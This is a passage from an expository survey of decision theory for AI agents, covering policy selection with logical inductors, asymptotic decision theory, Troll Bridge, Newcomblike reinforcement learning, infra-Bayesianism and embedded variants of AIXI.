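The early inductor must not be able to predict when the agent will explore, but the agent has no source of randomness. It can instead use a sentence that refers to its own price: "at stage f(n), this sentence costs less than one cent". If the price were predictably below a cent, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it; if the price were predictably above a cent, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it. The price therefore stays so close to one cent that no trader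 can tell which side it will fall on. The agent explores when the sentence is true, which happens about 1% of the time. Anyone who runs the inductor to stage f(n) can work out whether the agent explores, which is important in agent simulates predictor (ASP).

The list of programs has to grow with n, or it might never include the best one. But the longer the list, the more its highest estimate tends to overstate that program's value, much as the winner of an auction is often whoever overestimated the most. Suppose every program is worth nothing, and the estimates have random errors of typically $100. With ten programs, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about $150 on average, and with a thousand, about $320. A trader can profit by betting against every program whose estimate is close to the highest, and these bets bring the estimates down. The trader needs time to go through the list,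 so the list must grow slowly. Demski thinks a suitable rate exists but did not work it out.

### What choosing early gains

In LaVictoire's models of ASP, one party had more computing power and the other had stronger axioms. With logical inductors, only computing power matters, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. Suppose the predictor runs the inductor to stage g(n), later than f(n) but earlier than n, and puts $1,000,000 times the probability it gives to one-boxing in the opaque box.

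An agent that simply maximises using its latest beliefs does badly here. Suppose it usually takes one box, but explores 2% of the time, picking either act with equal probability. Its exploration depends on prices at stage n, which the predictor can't compute. The predictor can only assign one-boxing a probability of 99%, so it always puts in $990,000. The agent gets $990,000 when it takes one box and $991,000 when it explores and takes both. It learns that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and switches. The predictor then assigns one-boxing a probability of only 1% and puts in $10,000. Two-boxing now pays $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000, so the agent's experience still favours two-boxing. A 2018 post, *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, traces the failure to this kind of exploration, which the predictor is too weak to foresee.

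If the agent chooses early, the predictor can foresee its exploration too, because the choice of program depends only on prices at stage f(n) and the predictor has time to run the inductor that far. When the agent adopts "take both boxes" in an exploration step, the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. When it adopts "take one box", it gets $1,000,000. The early inductor learns these figures, so the agent normally adopts "take one box". By stage n the agent can tell that the box is full and that taking both would bring another $1,000, but its program doesn't use that information.

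If the predictor instead fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can gain up to $50 more on average by adopting a program that takes both boxes just under 5% of the time, at moments the predictor can't foresee. If f(n) were later than g(n), none of this would work. The agent would already know the prediction when it chose a program, and the predictor couldn't run the inductor far enough to determine the choice.

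In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, an agent that uses only its latest beliefs refuses to pay because it knows the digit has the losing parity. If the inductor can't yet predict the digit at the earlier stage f(n), it gives each parity a probability of about one half, and an agent that chooses its program using those beliefs chooses one that pays.

Choosing the policy early also gives the right answer about the termite letter, which is to refuse to pay. Like EDT, Demski's agent uses conditional probabilities, but it uses those from before any letter arrives, when the chance of termites is the same whether or not the owner would pay.

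Someone outside a decision problem can treat it as a function, putting different agents into it and comparing the results, but an agent inside it sees only one course of events. To handle logical counterfactuals, Demski argues, the agent can recover most of the function by going back to an early stage of its own reasoning, when it didn't yet know what it would do or what had been predicted. Each stage gives a somewhat different function, and none is more correct than the others. It would then be a mistake to search for the one true set of logical counterfactuals, but the agent would still need to know which stage to go back to.

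### Asymptotic decision theory

An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, gives the agent explicit functions of this kind. An "embedder" takes any strategy and returns the payoff an agent with that strategy would get. The agent starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies. It discards every embedder that returns the wrong payoff for the agent itself, a test known as the reality filter. It then picks the remaining embedder that returns the highest payoff for its best strategy, and follows that strategy. If the agent earns less than the predicted payoff, the embedder is less likely to pass the filter next time.

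In ASP, the correct embedder puts the strategy into both the choice and the prediction. It assigns a payoff of $1,000,000 to always taking one box, so an agent that uses it takes one box without needing to explore.

Whether the agent keeps using this embedder depends on the other embedders on the list. Another one might change only the choice and leave the prediction as it was. It also passes the reality filter, because both embedders give the same result for the agent's actual behaviour. If the predictor has come to expect one-boxing, the second embedder gives a payoff of $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, so the agent prefers it. If the agent then takes both boxes often, the predictor puts in less money and the first embedder becomes more attractive again. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the highest payoffs under the two embedders are equal when the agent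 takes one box 99.9% of the time. The agent then loses only about $1,000, but the same instability could cost more in other games.

Optimism also requires the list to be finite. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a button that always gives an electric shock. For every number k, an infinite list could include an embedder in which the button shocks the agent k times and then rewards it forever. However many shocks the agent has had, the list includes an embedder that fits them all and in which the next press brings a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

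The agent also sometimes does worse than the best fixed strategy on its list, contrary to a theorem in the original paper. In the counterexample, one of two boxes is pretty enough to be worth $10. Omega predicts which box an agent using asymptotic decision theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. Each time, the agent can work out afterwards that the other box would have paid more, so it never settles on one box. It takes the pretty box 50.5% of the time and earns about $5 a round, while an agent that always took the same box would average $505. Although the problem is plainly aimed at one decision theory, it met the original paper's standard of fairness, since any two agents who take the same box get the same payoff.

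An agent using asymptotic decision theory doesn't pay in the logical mugging, because the theory compares strategies using the agent's latest beliefs and no strategy changes the digit. An agent using Demski's algorithm does pay. The algorithm uses the early inductor's conditional expectations in place of a list of embedders. Unlike Demski's earlier method, it doesn't need to place each problem in a chosen series and average over that series.

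Another reason Demski preferred choosing early was that asymptotic decision theory seemed to do terribly in games. Its developers had set it aside because they thought it would crash when playing chicken against itself. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. The 2018 post found that this argument had confused an agent that considers one embedder with an agent that considers three. Unlike Demski's algorithm, asymptotic decision theory also has the advantage of not needing exploration.

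### How early to choose

The agent should choose its policy late enough to have reasonable beliefs, but before it learns the fact that it would do better to ignore. Suppose that the coin in problem n is a mathematical fact that the inductor settles at about stage n^(1/3), and that the inductor has no sensible beliefs about muggings before stage 50. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the early stage considers problem n itself and not an unspecified problem. In problem 1,000,000, the inductor settles the coin at about stage 100, so the agent should choose its policy at some point between stage 50 and stage 100.

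| Rule for the early stage | Early stage in problem 1,000,000 | What goes wrong there | When the agent starts to pay reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(n) = log₂ n | 20 | Its beliefs are still arbitrary | From about problem 10¹⁵ |
| f(n) = √n | 1,000 | It already knows the coin | Never |

With the logarithm, the agent gets the answer right only after about a quadrillion problems. Before then, it may pay, refuse, or adopt a program that does much worse than either. With the square root, its beliefs become sensible by problem 2,500, but by then it always knows the coin's outcome when it chooses, because √n is larger than n^(1/3).

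For this coin the fourth root would be a better rule. It stays below n^(1/3) and reaches stage 50 in problem 6,250,000. But if the coin took only n^(1/5) stages to settle, the fourth root would fail in every problem too. One can always pick a slower-growing f to cover easier coins, but then, in Demski's words, "you have to accept crazier possibilities". The results for the algorithm cover only its long-run behavior, and each decision comes at some finite n.

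In the comments, Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage. The agent would run the inductor to stage f(f(n)), use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs of stage f(n), and then use those to decide how to act on the beliefs of stage n. If f is the square root, as in the example above, the agent would make its first choice at stage √√n, the fourth root of n. It would start to pay in problem 6,250,000, as if it had used the fourth root from the beginning.

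Demski replied that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. An AI that ignores too much could hand control to beings we don't think exist, and one that uses too much could miss chances to cooperate. Martín Soto, who had tried several layers in joint work with Demski, found that they do not remove the trade-off. Adding layers protects better against harmful knowledge but gives more influence to a very early stage that may decide something silly. To avoid both dangers completely, the agent would have to know which facts to ignore, which it could know only by thinking about them first or by being lucky in its starting beliefs.

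Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and commit as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise a mugging. A special rule to ignore the coin would work, but many facts don't divide neatly into those to ignore and those to use. In the mugging, for example, the agent needs the digit to know which side of the deal it is on.

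The early stage could also adopt a program that waits and chooses a policy later. UDT 2, an informal successor to the original theory, works roughly like this, since it is meant to decide how long to think before choosing. When Paul Christiano asked how UDT 2 differed from the new agent, Demski said that UDT 2 had no precise definition and that f sets how updateless the new agent is. Waiting is useful only if the early stage can tell that it should wait. Demski's follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), points out that early beliefs would at least have to reflect how poor they are, and that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs after a short run. In the example, an inductor at stage 20 might be confidently wrong about muggings and see no reason to wait for stage 50.

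Soto returned to the trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), which calls the choice of what to update on a "free parameter". An agent doesn't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, they have already influenced the agent, and it loses the benefit of ignoring them. Otherwise, the agent is simply being updateless and must rely on its earlier beliefs.

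Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid learning anything, because it reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the trade-off is about whether to let an action depend on a fact, and that the answer varies with the prior. That seems right for Demski's algorithm. Its agent learns everything it can by stage n, and the difficulty is that it has to decide at stage f(n) how to use what it learns.

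Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on everything it computes and be updateless only about what it observes. The agent would then lose money in logical muggings, but the commenter expected these to be rare and found the alternatives much messier. Soto doubted that computation and observation can be separated so cleanly, and thought that some agents would still see an advantage in ignoring computations. The proposal needs no f, but it leaves ASP unsolved.

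This question also arises outside logical inductors. *Coherent Care* notes that a decision problem doesn't come with a prior, so UDT has to supply one, and that UDT's supporters still have to say which mathematical truths it should contain. CDT and EDT avoid this problem because they need only the agent's current beliefs. Soto mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor in which updateless policies are not too hard to compute and do well in the long run. The work assumes that the environment contains few facts that would be harmful to learn, in which case the choice of f would also matter less.

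Even the inductor's earliest stage can be too late to choose a policy. Demski imagines a designer who reads an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but it would rather plant them than never exist. If it hasn't yet inferred that it exists when it chooses a policy, it will choose to plant them. But if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent itself, or with data from its senses, the agent may be able to infer from the start that it exists, and then it has no reason to plant them.

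### Troll Bridge

A slower f can't solve the Troll Bridge problem, in which an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. The agent gets 5 for staying and 10 for crossing safely, but if it crosses while exploring, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.

An agent that begins with a low opinion of the bridge will cross only when it explores. The bridge will collapse each time, which seems to confirm the agent's opinion. This could just be bad luck in its starting beliefs. But according to an argument due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, the agent will stop crossing even if it begins with a high opinion and has crossed safely many times. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses in problem n, it gets 0".

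1. Suppose that the inductor has seen a proof of C by stage f(n), and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. For large enough n, the early inductor trusts what it has seen proved. It expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so the program with the highest estimate is one that stays.
3. An agent that crosses must therefore be exploring. The troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0, as C says.
4. This establishes that if C has a proof, C is true. The agent's proof system can go through the same steps, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.
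5. Once the early inductor has seen that proof, the agent stays put except when it explores.

The agent then gets 5 in nearly every problem, when it could have gotten 10. C is true of this agent, since it now crosses only when exploring. The proof misleads the agent in the same way as the proof in the 5-and-10 problem.

The agent would refuse to cross even if a collapse cost it very little. Suppose it got 4.99 when the bridge collapsed. Crossing would then risk only 0.01 for a possible gain of 5, but step 2 would still hold. The agent doesn't weigh the risk against the gain, because it has a proof that the bridge will collapse if it crosses. A simple learner that doesn't reason about proofs could do better. If its initial estimate of the payoff from crossing were high enough, it would cross whenever it wasn't exploring and keep getting 10.

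In ASP and the mugging, a slower f helps because the damaging fact takes longer to compute as n increases, but the proof in Troll Bridge doesn't get harder. If the inductor finds that proof at stage 1,000,000, the agent stops crossing at about problem 10¹² when f is the square root, and at a problem whose number has about 300,000 digits when f is log₂ n. Any f that grows without bound eventually reaches that stage. An f that stopped growing might avoid the proof, but the agent would then choose every later policy with the same limited beliefs.

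The troll is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since two agents who both cross can get different payoffs depending on why they crossed. But it punishes only the rare crossings made while exploring. The agent loses far more by refusing to cross at other times, when the troll would have left it alone.

Without exploration, an agent may reject an act merely because it has proved that it won't take it. Nesov's rule, under which an agent does the opposite of whatever it proves it will do, is meant to prevent the same error. But the troll punishes both safeguards, so an agent that relies on them is open to a different kind of misleading proof.

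Demski presented the argument as a sketch that still needed checking, and Christiano doubted that it worked. Christiano suggested considering a trader who holds 90% of the money in the market and is determined to bet that crossing is safe. Demski replied that this trader would lose everything at once in an inductor whose prices jump to 100% as soon as a statement is proved. Step 2 might fail in an inductor whose prices move towards 100% quickly but not immediately.

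Other ways of blocking the argument also target step 2. One variant of the logical inductor limits how many bets a trader can make, so a proof of C might not be enough to make the agent believe C. We then can't assume that a proof would stop the agent from crossing, so Löb's theorem no longer applies and the proof need not exist. Another approach separates what the agent expects to happen if it crosses from what it can prove about crossing, so a proof of C would not force it to expect a collapse. Both approaches require the agent to set aside some valid proofs when it decides, and someone has to specify which ones without making the agent careless about real dangers.

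### A policy the agent can't revise

The algorithm described so far chooses one act in each problem. If a problem requires several acts, the agent can choose one program at stage f(n) and use it throughout. Each time the agent acts, it gives the program its observations so far and the inductor's latest prices.

Demski thinks such an agent might not want to replace its program, leaving aside changes that only make the code faster and cases where Omega pays it to modify itself. If another program of similar speed would do better, the current one could use the inductor to predict what that program would do and then do the same. This would make the agent reflectively stable in a sense, but only if the early stage had happened to pick a program that looks for better ones. Otherwise the agent keeps following its policy, even if its later beliefs imply that the policy is a mistake.

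Suppose the agent chose a program at stage 20 and now, at stage 1,000,000, understands muggings far better. If it can't choose again, that understanding helps only as far as the program uses it. If it can choose again with everything it now knows, it will refuse to pay Omega, which its earlier self would have wanted to prevent. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow and still be stable, and thought this approach was unlikely to produce one. In 2025, Demski and colleagues reported that the joint work with Soto had led to a version of UDT for logical inductors, but "not a very good one", and had not led to a theorem that such an agent would leave itself unchanged.

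## Learning to act when the environment depends on the agent's policy

Most of the agents discussed so far start out knowing how the predictor works. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objects to this in the comments under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). A real agent has to learn what predictors do, so Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to study decisions apart from learning. Kosoy argues that if Newcomb's problem is repeated many times, any reinforcement learning algorithm (a program that learns by trial and error which acts bring rewards) will end up taking one box, because that earns more money. Whether this is true depends on what the predictor responds to.

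### Scoring each act separately

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) lets both depend on the agent's policy as well. In the paper's everyday example, other drivers treat a self-driving car as usual if it drives carefully on one randomly chosen day, but they cut it off if everyone knows that it always drives carefully.

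Their version of Newcomb's problem has one state. The clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are then:

- 10p for taking one box
- 10p + 5 for taking both
- p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole

A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. At p = 0.9 its estimates approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often, which lowers p. By p = 0.1 the estimates have fallen to 1 and 6, but the learner still favors two-boxing because its estimate remains 5 higher. The learner ends up earning 5 a round, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

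The policy's value increases with p at a rate of 5, but the learner estimates that one-boxing is worth 5 less than two-boxing. The difference of 10 comes from the policy's effect on the prediction. In Taylor's model of an exact copy, that 10 is the gain from the copy's one-boxing. The learner never observes the effect of the copy's action because it collects rewards only in the real room.

Kosoy's claim does hold if the predictor foresees each individual act. With a predictor who is right about 90% of acts, one-boxing brings 9 on average and two-boxing brings 6, and an ordinary learner will discover this. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) reported that unmodified learning algorithms reached the solution with the highest expected utility in their version of Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues think their version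 is more realistic for AI, because someone who reads a program's source code may learn the odds of each act without being able to foresee which one the program will choose.

Their main theorem concerns *ratifiable* policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act it sometimes takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that the agent follows that policy. A learner that keeps exploring, comes to make accurate estimates and increasingly favours the act that looks best can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that stopped exploring could settle on one box, but only because it would no longer test what taking both boxes yields.

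Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimate can't do that, so its policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues got better results from a learner that turns its estimates into graded probabilities. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, it usually learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three acts in which even this learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

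### Stable policies and optimal policies

Research on "performative" reinforcement learning deals with the same difficulty, though it grew out of work on predictions that change what they predict, such as traffic forecasts. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. They show that a learner can reach such a policy by repeatedly optimising against the environment its last policy produced, provided the environment doesn't react too sharply to changes in policy.

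In Newcomb's problem, stability is the wrong goal, because the only stable policy is the ratifiable one, always taking both boxes.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) measures a policy's distance from stability as the amount the agent could gain by switching policies if the environment stayed the same. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, this gap is 5p, so always one-boxing is the least stable policy. Mandal proves that a learner that randomises among policies can reach a weaker, "local" kind of stability however abruptly the environment reacts. In problems with a single state, such as this one, local stability is no weaker than the ordinary kind, so the result amounts to a guarantee of two-boxing.

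In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the best policy instead. Their algorithm tries pairs of slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and moves towards whichever gets more reward. In Newcomb's problem, this comparison would give the slope of +5. They give the first proof that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly and the agent to visit every state often enough. The agent must also receive a bonus for randomising that is large compared with the environment's response, so the algorithm optimises the reward plus the bonus.

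A learner could also estimate the value of whole policies from the start. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that such learners come to favour the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, here one-boxing. But there are far more policies than acts, and it was unclear how practical this approach would be in larger problems.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

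A predictor that runs the agent's program is also a problem for a Bayesian learner, which assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment and updates them as it observes more. The usual guarantees require the true description to be among those it considers. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent is too big to fit into its own space of hypotheses, because running the agent takes more computation than running any of its hypotheses. An environment that contains a copy of the agent is therefore also too big.

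Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Diffractor, allows hypotheses to be incomplete. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities within the set. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. For example, suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. If the payouts are equal, the agent plays the second machine, because its worst-case probability of paying out is 0.4 rather than 0.3.

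The agent can still learn which hypotheses are true. Kosoy's example is a repeated version of the termite letter. One hypothesis is that the probability of termites is 1% whatever the agent does. If this is true, an agent that refuses to pay is guaranteed to lose at most $10,000 a round on average. Another hypothesis is that there are never termites when the agent pays. This also fits everything the agent sees, but it doesn't determine whether a letter will come, so in the worst case the agent gets termites and no letter. An agent that learns well will in the long run earn at least what any true hypothesis in its prior guarantees, and here it can do that only by refusing.

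To represent a predictor, the set contains one environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. If the agent then acts against the expected policy, the situation is contradictory. *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, an introduction for beginners, assigns infinite utility to contradictions, a device known as the Nirvana trick. The worst case is then never a contradictory one. With $1 in the clear box and $100 in the opaque box when it is full, the payoffs are:

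| Policy | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $100 | Infinite | $100 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1 | $1 |

The agent takes one box. A commenter pointed out that an EDT agent who is certain the predictor is right would reason in much the same way. The author agreed, but replied that the two differ in counterfactual mugging. They differ because when an observation rules out some outcomes, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps those outcomes' contribution to expected utility as a fixed sum. Suppose Omega's coin has landed tails and Omega asks for $100. In the environment where Omega expected payment, the agent carries over ½ × $10,000 = $5,000 from heads, so paying is worth $5,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Paying is contradictory in the environment where Omega expected a refusal. Refusing is worth nothing where Omega expected it and is contradictory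 where Omega expected payment, so the agent pays.

The method fails in the transparent Newcomb problem, where the predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1 when it sees that the large box is full. Suppose the agent would leave the $1, but the predictor expects the agent to take it. The large box is then empty, so the agent never acts against the prediction and no contradiction arises. The worst case for every policy is therefore an empty box, and the agent sees no advantage in being willing to leave the $1.

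*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a condition called pseudocausality that excludes such cases. Roughly, the condition requires that no policy does worse than the best one solely because of what it prescribes in situations that never arise when the agent follows it. If the condition holds, an agent that is optimal in the infra-Bayesian model is also optimal in the original problem, in the limit where it cares equally about all future rounds.

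A small chance of error can restore the condition. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, a wrong expectation about the agent will eventually lead to a contradiction. In this version of the theory, a contradiction reduces an environment's weight instead of bringing infinite utility. With an error rate of 1%, an environment that is wrong about the agent for 100 rounds keeps only 37% of its weight. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer the better policy over a long enough series of rounds, but not in a single round.

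The theory can represent counterfactual mugging, but in 2019 Kosoy doubted that any agent could learn from experience that Omega responds to what that agent would have done in another outcome. Kosoy proposed letting the agent make temporary commitments so that it could observe how Omega responded.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) tests a working agent of this kind on a small version of Newcomb's problem.

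| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, she predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2α − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 2α).

For α = 0.75 this is ¼ + ½p, the dependence function for the 75% predictor that Cooper and colleagues consider. The agent's average reward is 10 times this probability, plus 1 − p for the clear box. The reward therefore changes with p at a rate of 20α − 11, so it increases with p when α is above 0.55.

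Accordingly, the agent always took both boxes when α was below 0.55 and one box when α was above it. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same. The agent also found the best policies, some of which require randomising, in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

The agent did not have to learn any of this. Aryal and colleagues gave it the whole reward table and the predictor's accuracy, and write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The agent calculated the expected reward of each policy in a list and picked the best. A UDT agent with the same information would do the same calculation. The experiment therefore confirms that the program works, but it doesn't test whether an agent can discover how a predictor responds.

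Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they didn't run CDT or EDT agents on the problem. They argue that a CDT agent would take both boxes and acknowledge that an EDT agent would take one, though they think it would do so for the wrong reason.

Another experiment, which had no predictor, did include Bayesian learners for comparison. The agents chose between two slot machines. One paid out more often, but in "risky" worlds it could also make the player lose 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't put a probability on being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian learner that started out believing only 1% were suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. With the correct starting belief, the Bayesian learner did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were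 risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically scored about 40 points less than the best policy, while a Bayesian learner with the correct belief scored less than one point below it.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies how such agents can learn efficiently. In its setting, a learner repeatedly picks an option while an adversary picks any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The learner's shortfall is the difference between the reward it could have guaranteed by knowing that hypothesis and the reward it gets. For hypotheses that consist of linear constraints on the average outcome, the paper gives a polynomial-time learner whose total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as √T. Several slight generalisations are NP-hard. The Newcomb problem of Bell and colleagues satisfies the linearity condition if each option stands for a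 value of p, because the average reward is 5 + 5p. The learner would then find that p = 1 is best, but only because it was choosing among policies from the start.

### The last predictor

Demski asked Kosoy what such an agent would do in a repeated version of agent simulates predictor (ASP), where the predictor is much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can model the predictor completely. The agent will discover that the predictor fills the box after the agent has taken one box for long enough, and will keep taking one box. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code, the agent will learn to take both boxes.

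The simplest predictor that learns expects the agent to repeat its last choice. With this predictor, taking one box costs the agent $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box at the next meeting. If the agent values a dollar at the next meeting as much as δ dollars today, it should learn to take one box whenever δ is above 0.001.

Demski objected that this depends on there being a next meeting. At its last meeting with a predictor, the agent has no future reward to protect, so it will take both boxes. The simple predictor would be fooled, and the agent would get $1,001,000. But even a weak predictor may be able to work out that an agent with nothing to protect will take both boxes, and so leave the opaque box empty. At the second-to-last meeting, the agent knows the opaque box will be empty next time whatever it does, so it again has no future reward to protect. The same reasoning applies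 back to the first meeting. Over 100 meetings, this agent earns $100,000, while one that predictably takes one box earns $100 million.

Kosoy replied to a related case, in which the agent discounts the future so steeply that the next meeting hardly matters to it. Kosoy thinks this agent should take both boxes, because it "prefers sacrificing the future for short term gain". That is a good answer if the predictor responds only to past choices, because the agent then gets an extra $1,000 today and gives up only future money that it barely values.

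Impatience is a bad reason to take both boxes if the predictor can foresee today's choice. The two-boxer then gets $1,000 today, while an agent that predictably takes one box gets $1,000,000. Even someone who cares only about today would prefer the larger sum. Demski made this point by supposing that both the agent and the predictor have time to think before their first meeting. The usual causal argument for taking both boxes still applies, but it doesn't depend on impatience.

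Kosoy then questioned whether a weak predictor could be right at its first meeting with a much more powerful agent, which could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but had no reason to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was right. If it had learned this from a series of other predictors, it would also have learned that taking one box correlates with finding the box full.

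This second reply works if the predictors foresee individual acts, because the agent then has a reason to take one box that doesn't depend on later meetings and so applies even at the last one. Demski agreed that learning gives the right result with a perfect predictor, however impatient the agent is. But if the predictors foresee only the agent's policy, as in the model of Bell and colleagues, two-boxing earns more at every meeting. For an agent that judges by those rewards, the only reason to keep taking one box is its concern for later meetings.

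Kosoy is mainly interested in agents that care almost as much about distant rewards as about immediate ones, because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn. Losing only the last round would barely reduce such an agent's total reward, but losing every round back to the first would reduce it a great deal.

Demski's own solution was for the agent to choose early, as in the policy selection algorithm. The agent could learn to do this by spending the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind. If it noticed too late that choosing early works better, its best option would probably be to take both boxes.

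Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched how an infra-Bayesian agent might learn it. Suppose the predictor sees the agent's current state, including any random bits it will use, and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs that need more compute than the predictor has, in which case the predictor may assume two-boxing. (Kosoy used a prisoner's dilemma, but the argument is the same.) The agent can learn the hypothesis "if I run only programs the predictor can simulate and take one box, the box will be full", which guarantees it $1,000,000. It might also learn exactly how the prediction depends on its own state. But that hypothesis leaves open which state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only $1,000 and doesn't affect what the agent does.

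The agent's ability to simulate the predictor then does no harm. Because the hypothesis concerns a single meeting, it gives the agent a reason to take one box at the last meeting too. But the agent needs enough earlier meetings to learn the hypothesis, and it has to treat the decision to run a program as an act with its own consequences. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built couldn't do this because it chose only between boxes.

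## World models that contain the agent itself

AIXI is the clearest example of an agent whose hypotheses about the world cannot include the agent itself. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment, meaning every program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It gives a program of n bits a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, shifts weight towards programs that predict well, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of these environments can contain AIXI or a perfect simulation of it.

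AIXI might still forecast such a world fairly well. Demski and Garrabrant note that the total error of its forecasts can exceed that of any computable predictor by only a limited amount. The known results about its actions are weaker, because they assume the true environment is among its hypotheses.

One way to remove the separation between agent and environment is to let the hypotheses cover the agent's actions too. In the most extreme proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is just some of the bits in the program that runs the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that this proposal assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. They study a much smaller change to AIXI.

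### Predicting actions and observations together

Joint AIXI treats its history as a single sequence of alternating actions and observations, and considers every program that might have produced the whole sequence. To judge an action, it conditions on having taken it, so the action counts as evidence for the programs that predicted it. This makes joint AIXI a kind of EDT agent, although it conditions on one action at a time rather than on a whole policy. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

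Wyeth and Hutter try it in a very simple environment. In each round the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, because one of its hypotheses is a program that echoes the action, which always predicts the reward correctly. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions, so "the reward echoes the action" is incomplete. A program that echoes the action and treats each action as a coin toss gives any particular series of 20 actions a probability of about one in a million. It can lose posterior weight to programs that predict the actions better, even if they predict the rewards worse.

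A theorem that Hutter proved with Tor Lattimore and Vaibhav Gavane in 2011 implies that an adversary who picks the actions can keep exploiting this. The adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose actions so that, infinitely often, the predictor gives the correct reward a probability that falls short of 1 by more than some fixed amount.

Some programs stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. A normalised version divides them by their sum. Suppose joint AIXI gave 0.60 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, and left 0.39 for the sequence ending there. The normalised probability of the correct reward would be 0.60/0.61, or about 98%. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised version learns to predict every deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. So in the long run, any probability that the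 ordinary version doesn't give to the correct reward from the echo is for the sequence ending, not for the wrong reward. Nobody knows whether normalising also works for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

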